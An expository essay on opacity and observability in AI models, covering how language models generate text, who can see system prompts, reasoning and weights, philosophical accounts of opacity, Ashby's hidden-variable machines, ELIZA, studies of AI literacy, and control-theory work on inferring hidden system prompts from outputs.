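# Opacity, Observability and Explanation in AI: Do Hidden Internals Make Models Seem Miraculous?

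## What do opacity, observability and explanation mean for an AI model?

In writing about artificial intelligence, a system is opaque when people cannot explain its behaviour. Writers mostly use the term for machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning models that take in text and produce more text. The people who build them can seldom say why a model produced one sentence and not another.

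How opaque a system is depends on the observer, meaning anyone who studies it, because observers differ in which of its variables they can see. A variable is hidden from an observer if it affects the system's behaviour but the observer cannot see it. The state of a system is the set of values that, together with the input, determine what it does next. Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its state from its inputs and outputs. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby suggested in 1956 that a system with unobserved variables may seem to have miraculous properties. This raises the question of how much of people's puzzlement over AI models would remain if they could see every variable.

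### How a language model produces text

A user might ask gpt-oss-120b, a model whose construction is public, "What is the capital of France?" OpenAI released the model in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone may download and run it, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions.

The model receives more than the user's question. Software first wraps the question in a chat format, with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. A system prompt usually precedes the user's message. It contains instructions from whoever provides the service, and the user often does not see it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system instructions over the user's when the two conflict.

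A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, such as common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens. The model looks up a list of 2,880 numbers for each token in a table and starts its computation from these lists.

The lists pass through 36 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block carries information forward from earlier tokens, for example from "France" to the question mark. The other block contains 128 small networks called "experts", and a routing step selects four of them for each token. Both blocks combine the numbers they receive with weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and add the result to the token's list. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the text.

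After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all 201,088 tokens, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If "The" had a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, about six runs in ten would open with "The" and three in ten with "Paris". The program adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the whole computation until it draws a token that marks the end. "The capital of France is Paris." takes about seven rounds.

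Programs keep some activations from one round to the next to save time, but they could recompute them from the text and the weights. The state of a language model therefore consists of the text so far, the weights, the settings, the random number that determines each draw, and any small effects of the hardware on the arithmetic. Training data are not part of the state because they affect the answer only through the weights.

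Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in text, before the answer. The same loop produces it, token by token. OpenAI's guide for software developers includes a sample response to the France question with a summary of the reasoning. According to the summary, the model planned to add a hint of the city's history, art and culture, then preferred to keep the reply short. The answer is one plain sentence that gives no sign of the plan. On harder problems, the reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

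### Who can see what

Access to a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers is usually as follows. The customer in the third column writes software that sends text to the model through a programming interface. An auditor's access varies a good deal, depending on what the developer agrees to.

| Variable | Ordinary user | Customer using the programming interface | Outside auditor | Developer |
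|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Often not | Their own, but not always text that the provider adds | By agreement | Yes |
| Full chain of thought | Usually a summary at most | Usually a summary at most | By agreement | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Usually not | Sometimes, for the likeliest tokens | By agreement | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Only with special access | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Only with special access | Yes |
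| Training data | No | No | Seldom in full | Yes, but far too much to read |
| Server conditions (hardware, software version, other traffic) | No | Mostly not | Seldom | Yes, if someone logs them |

Several of these entries depend only on company policy, and the chain of thought is the clearest case. OpenAI's customers pay for every reasoning token and can see how many there were, but they can read only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the Claude models, the customer's software receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and passes it back unchanged as the conversation continues. The customer cannot read it, and no setting returns it unencrypted. A different model writes the summary, which Anthropic's newer models provide only if the customer asks for it.

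Anthropic used to be more open about its models' reasoning. According to an older page, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its reasoning in full, and customers who needed full reasoning from the Claude 4 models could, in rare cases, contact the sales team. Anthropic now says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason.

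Someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can observe nearly as much of it as its developer can, including the weights, activations, probabilities and raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the company's hosted models do not offer the raw chain of thought. The download does not include the training data, which the model card describes in a few sentences as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered to remove hazardous material, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024.

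### Lack of access and complexity

Opacity from lack of access occurs when an observer does not understand a system because someone withholds part of it or nobody has measured it. A secret system prompt is opaque in this way, since an observer could read it in a few minutes if the provider published it. Opacity from complexity occurs when the observer can inspect every part and still does not understand the system, as can happen with a file of 116.8 billion weights.

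Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) drew a finer division, naming three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at the scale where they become useful. The first is a problem of access and the third a problem of complexity. Technical illiteracy fits neither category well, since a judge who receives a program's source code has access to it but may not understand it, while a competent programmer might find the same code easy. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's diagnosis of a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and reasoning on a human scale. Training adjusts billions of numbers at once to reduce errors, and nothing in that procedure requires the resulting steps to match concepts that people have.

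The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for knowing whether and why its result is right. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. A secret prompt makes a chatbot opaque to its users but not to its provider, and this opacity is not essential because it would end if the prompt leaked. Humphreys considered most computer simulations essentially opaque because their calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

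The essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* applies the idea to language models. It notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and that after a failure investigators may be unable to tell which prompts or internal states caused it. A log of the prompts would resolve the uncertainty about prompts, but a log of the internal states would be very large and would not by itself identify the cause.

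Creel thinks that speed doesn't make a computation opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can go through it afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle. The model gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 160 years to check a single token by hand.

Someone who traced every step of a computation might still not understand the result. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg: a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Creel reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks. An observer with the weights and the input could trace each neuron's response, at least in a smaller network, and so predict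 how the network will classify an image, but would still not know why the classification succeeds or how much each neuron contributed to it. Humphreys's definition of opacity fits this case a little awkwardly, because the person with the tape seems to know every element. It covers the case only if patterns such as turbulence also count as relevant elements. Humphreys's account allows this, because which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process.

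Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and classifies the rest by the kind of knowledge that is missing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the system's overall algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others, and Creel gives ordinary examples of such gaps. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that had gone unnoticed, which was a failure of structural transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and detecting this requires run transparency because reading the code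 will not reveal it.

Functional transparency is the hardest kind to achieve in a language model. Engineers know the training algorithm, and anyone can read the architecture of gpt-oss, but nobody has stated the rules that the trained weights carry out. A customer of a hosted model lacks run transparency largely because the servers belong to someone else, so this kind of opacity can come from lack of access as easily as from complexity.

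### What counts as an answer to "why did it do that?"

Even an observer with full access has to settle what kind of answer would do. A loan decision simple enough to work out on paper makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants like this:

score = 2 × income − 2 × debt − 10 × house moves in the past five years

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank lends at 60 points or more. An applicant earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and has moved once. The score is 80 − 20 − 10 = 50, so the bank refuses the loan.

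A statistician who had never seen the formula might reply that the bank turns down nine in ten people with this sort of income who have moved lately. This answer is a prediction, which may be quite reliable and still leave the applicant unsatisfied. Creel describes a parallel in political science, Ray Fair's 1978 model, in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win again. The correlation is fairly robust, but later writers objected that it would not be a satisfying theory until someone explained the processes behind it.

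The formula and the arithmetic give the mechanism. Some philosophers hold that a scientific explanation must identify a system's parts and the causal relations among them. Creel notes that, on this view, a record of inputs and outputs is not enough.

The applicant may care more about what would have changed the outcome. This question has at least three correct answers. An income of 45,000, a debt of 5,000, or not having moved would each have brought the score to 60. All three follow from the same mechanism, which gives no reason to prefer one over another. Only the answers about income and debt help someone who wants to apply again, because nobody can undo a move.

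The refusal also has a cause in training. Suppose the bank fitted its formula to loans from the years after a local mine closed, when many borrowers moved away and defaulted. With records from any other period, the formula would have given house moves no weight, and the applicant would have scored 60 and received the loan. So the refusal can be traced to the mine's closure, which appears nowhere in the formula. Creel discusses a real case, the risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing. Some count prior arrests, so where the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores are skewed against that group. To find this skew, one has to know how the data was collected, because the code doesn't show it.

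A reason, by contrast, is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision. The bank might say it refused the loan because people who move house are less likely to repay. If that pattern ended with the upheaval around the mine, the reason is a bad one, even though the mechanism has not changed. The bank might also write in its letter that it doubted the applicant's job security, which sounds sensible but corresponds to nothing in the formula. Creel reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, and each of the applicant's five answers could pass for such an explanation.

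The reasons for an output are harder to find in the mechanism of a neural network than in a formula with three terms. Creel observes that medical diagnosis systems weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, and that they contain all the information that produces the diagnosis but no reasons in a form a doctor could understand.

The answers also require different kinds of access. A user can ask a model many versions of a question to try to predict its answers and find which changes alter them, though random sampling and an unseen system prompt will make the results harder to interpret. Studying the mechanism requires weights and activations, which the developers of most commercial models share with only a few outsiders. A cause in training is hard to establish without the training data, which even someone who has downloaded gpt-oss does not have. Anyone can ask a model for its reasons, but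 the reply is another output of the same loop and may not describe what produced the earlier answer.

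## Why can a machine with hidden parts seem to work miracles?

Two people watching the same system can describe it differently because one sees a part that the other cannot. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used this fact to explain how a machine or a brain might seem miraculous. He directed research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, and wanted methods for studying systems as complicated as a human patient.

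Most of Ashby's chapter on black boxes assumes an observer like a ship's engineer, whose dials show everything about the engine's state. Towards the end, he supposes that some of the dials are hidden or missing. The system made up of the remaining variables may then develop "remarkable, even miraculous, properties".

His everyday example is conjuring, which looks miraculous because the audience cannot observe all the variables that matter. Suppose a spectator picks a card and a blindfolded conjuror names it. An assistant in the third row has seen the card and signals it to him with coded coughs. Most of the audience doesn't notice the coughs, so the conjuror seems to read the spectator's mind, but anyone who knows the code can hear the assistant telling him the card.

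Ashby then suggested that some of the brain's "miraculous" properties, such as "foresight" and "intelligence", may be miraculous only because nobody has yet observed all the significant variables. He offered no evidence about any particular property, but he expected the subject to matter in psychology, since a psychologist with a neurotic patient or a rat in a maze cannot directly observe what happens in the brain.

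### One machine and two observers

Ashby worked the idea out on a small imaginary machine with two parts, A and Z. Both parts receive the same input, and Z also affects A. The observers want to know when A will show a certain behaviour, B. The machine follows two rules:

- Z is in state y exactly when the previous input was µ.
- A shows B when the present input is α and Z is in state y.

Suppose that the machine receives the inputs α α µ α α µ µ α, and that the input before these was α.

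| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | α | µ | α | α | µ | µ | α |
| Is Z in state y? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does B appear? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Observer One can see the input, A and Z, so nothing the machine does is surprising to this observer. B appears at steps 4 and 8 because the input is α and Z is in state y. At step 7 Z is also in state y, but the input is µ, so B does not appear.

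Observer Two can see the input and A, but not Z. The input α arrives five times, and B appears two of those times. At steps 4 and 5 the machine receives the same input but behaves differently. Observer Two cannot predict B from what is visible at the time. But looking back through the record, Observer Two finds that B appears whenever α comes directly after µ, and never otherwise. From then on, Observer Two can predict B as well as Observer One can.

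This works because "µ one step ago" and "Z in state y now" always occur together, so anyone who knows one also knows the other. Ashby adds that the two observers could now argue about whether the machine has a memory. Observer One says it has none, since its present state accounts for everything it does. Observer Two says it must have a memory, since its behaviour depends on the past. Ashby doesn't take sides because they are talking about different systems, only one of which includes Z.

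Ashby concluded that memory is a relation between a system and an observer, and that explaining behaviour by memory amounts to admitting that one cannot observe the whole system. In his example, a visitor sees a friend's dog run to a corner and cringe when a car goes past. The visitor can't explain this until the friend says that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The accident left some trace in the dog, and an observer who could see that trace could explain the behaviour without mentioning the accident. Ashby warns against imagining that the dog "has" a memory as it might have a patch of black hair, and then looking for it.

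When a chatbot refers to something the user wrote ten minutes earlier, the user may well say that it remembers. An engineer who knows that the model's input includes the whole conversation can instead explain the reply by the text in the current input.

Observer Two succeeds only because the record of inputs contained the missing information. If someone had set Z by hand before the observations began, or if a coin toss inside the box had determined Z, earlier inputs would not have revealed its state. Ashby allows for this in his general rule, which he limits to the claim that the observer *may* be able to restore predictability by taking the past into account.

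### Blurred distinctions

An observer who reads every dial can still go wrong if the dials are too coarse. Ashby describes a machine with five states that always moves from a to e, from c to a and from d to b, and stays at b or e once it gets there. Suppose an observer cannot tell a, b and c apart and calls them all P, and likewise calls both d and e Q. The observer will see P sometimes lead to Q, when the machine was in a, and sometimes to P again, when it was in b or c. The machine will look erratic, although nothing about it is random. Ashby expects the observer to be dissatisfied with the measurements and look for finer ones.

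A different grouping of the same five states makes the machine look perfectly regular. Suppose the observer confuses a with d and calls both K, confuses b with e and calls both M, and sees c clearly and calls it L. Then K always leads to M, L always leads to K, and M always stays at M. This observer also misses real differences, but those differences never affect which group comes next.

Ashby's own example therefore shows that hidden detail does not always make a system puzzling. Much of science depends on being able to ignore detail. We can tell that the product of an odd and an even number is even without knowing the numbers, and a biologist can study how a bird builds its nest without following the neurons in its brain. Ashby thought such simplification almost unavoidable for very large systems, because nobody could take in every variable.

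### Does explanation remove the magic?

Eight years before Ashby's book, Alan Turing made a related point about intelligence in "Intelligent Machinery", which he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". In a passage quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing held that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, they are little tempted to call it intelligent. So two people may disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent.

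Turing's remark about a plan adds a condition missing from Ashby's argument, that a machine seems intelligent only if its behavior has enough order to suggest a plan without making the plan obvious. An observer who sees only P and Q will probably think the machine is faulty, and few people find a faulty machine miraculous. A hidden variable can help to suggest a plan, but it can just as easily make the behavior look like noise.

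Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program called ELIZA that gave this impression. It held typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the word it found. A rule could, for example, turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" When it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply.

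In the introduction to his paper on the program ELIZA, Weizenbaum (1966) applies the maxim that "to explain is to explain away" to artificial intelligence. AI programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explains the inner workings in plain language, the "magic crumbles away" and a collection of simple procedures remains. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding the program as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reconsider ELIZA in this way, and he remarked that few programs had ever needed it more.

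Contrary to the maxim, some people who confided in ELIZA still felt close to it after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked and that it understood nothing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. His secretary, who had watched him build the program over many months, insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes him recalling that he was startled by how deeply people became involved with the program and how readily they treated it as human.

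These are anecdotes, mainly from Weizenbaum. They also concern attachment, which may persist after a machine stops seeming magical. Many people confide in a diary without supposing that it understands them. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but she may not have known its rules well enough to think she could have written it. Still, the anecdotes make it doubtful that a short explanation is enough to change how people treat a machine.

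### Three meanings of "miraculous"

Someone who calls a machine miraculous may mean that its behaviour is unpredictable, that it seems to know something it had no way of finding out, or that it can do more than anyone expected. Hidden variables can produce all three impressions, but they explain some better than others.

Ashby's argument works best for unpredictability. Observer Two, who looks only at the present input, sees α lead to B two times out of five, but seeing Z as well would remove all doubt. The same reasoning applies when a language model gives two different answers to one question, because an observer who could see the random numbers and the rest of the state could work out which answer it would give. But hidden variables do not always make behaviour unpredictable. If Z had stayed in state y throughout, B would have followed every α, and Observer Two would have thought the machine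 very simple. Behaviour can also be unpredictable when nothing is hidden, because an observer who sees everything may still lack the time to do the calculation.

In a card trick, the conjuror seems to know something they could not know. Information about the card must reach the conjuror somehow, but the audience has ruled out every route it can see. Pointing out the route they missed explains the trick. Z is such a route in Ashby's machine. It carries information forward, so that at step 4 the part A responds to a µ that is no longer in its input. Similarly, a chatbot may startle a user by recommending a nearby café when the user has never told it where they live, but the provider's software may have put the user's city in the system prompt.

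Sometimes, though, the clue is in plain view but the observer does not know what it means. A doctor may guess a patient's trade from the calluses on his hands, which the patient can see too. The patient does not know which calluses go with which trades, and more information about his own hands would not tell him.

The distinction matters for a study that Campolo and Crawford (2020) discuss at length in *Enchanted Determinism*. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, trained a program to infer sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating website. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model used the scores to classify people. The program was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information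 about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret, and suggested that hormones before birth might explain the link.

The human judges had pictures of the faces, so the program did not need a secret source of information to do better. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures which patterns it used. Campolo and Crawford point out that programs of this kind often pick up spurious patterns, for example in the backgrounds of pictures, and that results "consistent" with a theory about hormones are no evidence of a biological mechanism. If the program relied on grooming or on the angle at which people photographed themselves, it learned about habits on a dating site and nothing about the effects of hormones. To find out, someone would have to alter the photographs or study how the program used its scores.

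A machine that does more than people expected is a different case, because the surprise depends on what they expected. Ashby discusses this under "emergent" properties. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but mixing them produces a solid, which surprises someone who knows only that each is a gas. Ashby held that someone who fully knew how the parts respond to one another could have predicted the solid, and that a new property "emerges" only for observers whose knowledge of the parts is incomplete.

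In practice, people often lack that knowledge even though nobody has hidden anything from them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A reporter for *Wired* said that no human would ever make its 37th move in the second game, and Lee said afterwards that he was speechless. Every stone was visible. DeepMind's engineers could also read the numbers inside the program, but a Go player can't tell from a list of numbers why a move is good.

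The move was still good, and it would remain good if someone explained it completely. The comparison with conjuring can mislead here. Learning about the coughs shows a spectator that the conjuror cannot read minds, but learning how a pocket calculator multiplies gives no reason to doubt that it can. An explanation discredits an apparent ability only when it shows that the system was doing something other than what people gave it credit for. This was true of ELIZA, whose rules could produce a suitable question without any grasp of what the user had said.

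Ashby's argument about the brain concerns only whether its "foresight" and "intelligence" are miraculous, though his quotation marks around those words may suggest some doubt about them. A woman who foresaw rain and took an umbrella to work would still have foreseen it even if scientists could one day trace, neuron by neuron, how she came to take the umbrella.

### Who finds AI magical?

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". American Scientist's *Escaping AI’s Magic Black Box* (2025) applies the line to chatbots, which give users what they ask for without explaining how. If Turing and Weizenbaum were right about the effect of understanding, people who know more about AI should find it less magical.

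Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested this in a marketing research project, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In one study, 1,006 people, recruited to match the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and region, took a 25-question test on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The median score was 13. Participants then rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and the claim that AI seems to conjure answers out of thin air.

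People with higher test scores rated AI as less magical. Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.09 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.11), so two people ten answers apart would differ by about 0.9 points on average. The correlation was about −0.34, so test scores account for roughly 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. In another study, which gave 1,000 participants a different test of 17 questions, each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.13 points lower, but the correlation was weaker, at about −0.21.

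People in the second sample also rated how capable AI is at tasks such as composing a song or driving a car. Those who knew less about AI thought it less capable, although they found it more magical and felt more awe. People evidently don't need a high opinion of AI's abilities to find it magical. Those who expect little of AI may be more surprised when it writes a good poem, but Tully and colleagues did not measure surprise.

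Tully and colleagues mainly studied who wants to use AI, and mostly found that people who know less about it want to use it more. Most people polled beforehand had guessed the opposite, and all 36 executives asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI. In the representative American sample, preference for AI over a human was about 0.10 points lower for each extra correct answer, across tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Tully and colleagues attribute this to the sense of magic, but by their own estimate magic accounts for only 0.01 to 0.03 points of the link, at most about a third. In a later study, the pattern reversed for tasks that did not call for distinctly human qualities, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

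These studies measured what people already knew and taught them nothing new, so they do not show that learning about AI makes it seem less magical. People who enjoy the mystery may instead avoid reading about how AI works. The results still bear on Ashby's argument. Hardly anyone in these samples could have inspected the weights or activations of a commercial model, so much the same variables were hidden from high and low scorers, yet they differed in how magical AI seemed to them. A general idea of what kind of machine AI is may be enough to weaken the impression of magic, even when its parts stay hidden. This fits Turing's remark about the observer's training better than it fits the picture of the missing dials.

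### The criticism of "enchanted determinism"

Campolo and Crawford object to talk of magic because of what it allows companies to do. They use the term *enchanted determinism* for talk that presents deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet accurate enough to detect people's identities, emotions and characters. The name alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who called modern life "disenchanted" because people believe that they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. Even experts describe deep learning in the language of magic, although it is a form of calculation.

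Campolo and Crawford collected examples of experts describing AI as magic or something like it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an interviewer in 2018 that deep learning was to a large extent "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi, of Google, compared the field to alchemy. Campolo and Crawford think that such language protects the people who build these systems. If nobody can understand how a program reached its decision, its makers can say they couldn't have known it would do harm. The program's reported accuracy also makes the decision hard to dispute, for instance for a defendant whom it has judged likely to reoffend. In AlphaGo's case, they write, talk of genius and beauty drew attention away from the expensive computers doing statistical analysis on a huge scale.

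Their quotations and case studies show that experts and journalists talk this way, but not whether the talk has helped any company escape a lawsuit or a regulation.

One can also reply that the experts were telling the truth. Russell used the word "magic" while explaining that researchers had only begun to understand why deep learning works as well as it does. Hiding that gap would have misled the public more than the word did. Campolo and Crawford accept that the theory is lacking, and add that a surprising amount of human knowledge is also hard to put into words. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, similarly accuses the AI industry of myth-making, but grants that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was accurate when he wrote that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

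The critics prefer the plainer description that AlphaGo performed mathematical optimisation. This is true, but it cannot explain why the 37th move was good, because it applies equally to the game AlphaGo lost to Lee. A reader who accepts it as an explanation may think there is nothing left to find out.

Not knowing how a model works also does not have to excuse its developer. Doctors have long prescribed some medicines without knowing how they work, and regulators still require manufacturers to show that those medicines are safe. If a developer admits that it cannot explain its model, a court or a hospital could take that as a reason not to use the model for important decisions. The critics are right to complain when a company uses the admission to avoid questions that it could answer.

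Salvaggio lists several such questions, including what the system prompt contains, which data went into training, and how the provider's software alters a user's text before the model receives it. Elon Musk promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI" before his company released its model Grok. Salvaggio traces Grok's distinctive character to an instruction in its hidden system prompt to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Anyone allowed to read that instruction could understand it without a theory of neural networks.

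## How much of a model's inner state can be worked out from its outputs?

A user can try to infer a hidden system prompt from what the model writes. Observer Two similarly recovered the state of the hidden part Z of Ashby's machine from the record of inputs. Engineers often have the same problem, because the sensors on an engine or an aircraft measure only some of the quantities that matter. Control theory gives them an exact test of whether the readings are enough to work out the rest.

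### Kalman's test

Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer, developed the test around 1960. It applies to linear systems, in which each new value is a sum of fixed multiples of the old values. A simple case is a train on a straight track at constant speed. Its state consists of its position p, in kilometres, and its velocity v, in kilometres per minute. Every minute the position grows by v and the velocity stays the same:

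p(next) = p + v

v(next) = v

Engineers write the coefficients of these rules as a matrix, A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], with one row for each rule. A second matrix, C, describes what the observer can see. If the observer sees only the train's position, C = [1, 0], meaning one times the position plus zero times the velocity.

Suppose this observer reads 3 km and, a minute later, 5 km. The first reading is p and the second is p + v, so the velocity must be 2 km per minute. Kalman's test checks whether the readings from a linear system determine its state in this way. It stacks C on top of CA (and, for larger systems, CA², CA³ and so on, until there is one block for each state variable) and computes the rank of the stack. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which is also the number of independent facts about the state that the readings contain. Here the rows are [1, 0] and [1, 1],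 so the rank is 2. This matches the number of state variables, so the system is observable.

Someone who sees only the speedometer has C = [0, 1]. The product CA is also [0, 1], so the stack has rank 1. This observer reads 2 every time, and the train could be anywhere on the line no matter how many readings they take.

The test assumes that the observer knows A. The readings of 3 km and 5 km gave the right velocity only because the train kept a constant speed. If it had been braking, it would have been going faster than 2 km per minute at the first reading. An observer who doesn't know the rules has to work them out from the same readings, which is a harder problem.

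### What no experiment can recover

An observer who knows all of a machine's rules may still be unable to work out which state it started in. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved this in 1956. A lamp with a red button and a blue button illustrates his result. It is lit in state d and dark in states a, b and c.

| Present state | After the red button | After the blue button |
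|---|---|---|
| a (dark) | d | c |
| b (dark) | a | c |
| c (dark) | d | d |
| d (lit) | b | b |

Suppose the lamp is dark and in state a. If the observer presses red, the lamp lights up, which rules out b. But it would also have lit up from c, and either way it is now in state d, so no later test can show whether it started in a or c. If the observer presses blue instead, the lamp stays dark, which rules out c but leaves a and b, and again both lead to the same state. For any two of the dark states, there is a button that would distinguish them, but after pressing one button the observer can no longer learn what the other would have shown about the starting state.

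An observer with two identical lamps could work out their hidden state by pressing red on one and blue on the other. Ashby made a similar point about experiments that cannot be undone. Someone testing an unfamiliar enemy mine may get only one attempt, while a psychologist whose rat has learned the maze can start again with another rat. Chatbot users are usually in the psychologist's position, because they can open a new conversation, probably with the same hidden prompt, and ask a different question.

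Ashby described a further limit, which more copies cannot remove. He imagined two sealed machines. In one, the input turns an axle connected by a spring to a heavy wheel that dips into a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If someone adjusts the electrical parts to match the spring, the wheel and the friction of the liquid, both output dials will show the same readings for any sequence of inputs. An observer who cannot see inside the machines could never tell them apart by testing them.

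Ashby called such machines isomorphic, meaning roughly that they share the same pattern. Behaviour can identify a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", so it may reveal the pattern but not which machine with that pattern is in the box. It leaves the wiring equally uncertain. If a current flows only when two relays are both on, the relays may be connected one after the other, but countless other circuits would behave the same way.

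A neural network's outputs don't fully determine its internals. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, the file of weights changes but every output stays the same. Networks with much deeper differences could also agree on every output. Researchers can tell such networks apart by inspecting their internals, but they may still find several mechanisms that fit a network's behavior.

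### Models whose state is their text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of observability to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, and believed they were the first to do so. The title comes from their question, asked partly in jest, of whether language models could have "feelings", which they defined as inner processes that do not show in the output. They added that they were not suggesting that models are sentient.

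Kalman's test does not apply directly to language models, because they are not linear. Liu and colleagues explain that a later version for nonlinear systems assumes that everything changes smoothly, while a model's text changes by whole tokens. The observer therefore has to search through the possible states.

Liu and colleagues treat the weights as the rules and the text in the model's context window as the state. The context window is the text that the model can take into account. It holds a fixed number of tokens, and in their description each new token pushes out the oldest one. Suppose the window holds four tokens and an observer has not seen the prompt. The model writes "Paris", "is", "very" and "old". After the first word, the observer knows one token of the state. After the fourth, the observer knows the whole state, because the words the observer has read have replaced the prompt.

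Their first theorem generalises this example. If the model's steps involve no randomness, its present state is reconstructible (an observer can recover it from the output) once the model's own text has filled the window. The original prompt has dropped out of the window by then, and the observer may never learn it. An observer who also saw the prompt knows the state from the beginning.

The proof takes a few lines, and the observer doesn't need to know the rules, since the state appears on the screen. The result has limited practical use, because a context window may hold more than 100,000 tokens and few replies are that long. It also covers only the text, so a customer of a hosted model cannot work out the activations.

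The result depends on the model having no memory except its text. In a second theorem, Liu and colleagues prove that a model that feeds lists of numbers back into itself, instead of words, can be built so that its visible output is the same whatever state it started in. An observer could not work out that starting state from the output. The theorem does not show that any existing model behaves this way.

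*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies control theory to Mamba, a type of language model whose memory is a list of hidden numbers that it updates as it reads. The paper treats observability as a matter of degree. The more strongly the hidden numbers affect the scores for the next token, the more of the model's internal processing shows in its predictions.

### Hidden system prompts

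Ordinary language models also stop being transparent in this way if the provider adds a system prompt that the user cannot see. Software keeps the prompt at the front of the context window, so the model's output never pushes it out. The prompt affects every token the model writes, as Z affected A in Ashby's machine.

To measure how well the output gives the prompt away, Liu and colleagues define the *indistinguishable set*. The observer knows what the user typed and what the model wrote. The set contains every sequence of internal states that could have produced this text, given the user's message and any of the hidden prompts the provider might have chosen. In symbols:

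I(u | p) = { y in R(p) : π(y) = u }

Here p is the user's message, u is the visible text, R(p) is the collection of internal sequences that the possible hidden prompts can produce after p, and π is the step that turns internal values into words. The observer can identify the internal sequence if the set has one member, but not if it has 35.

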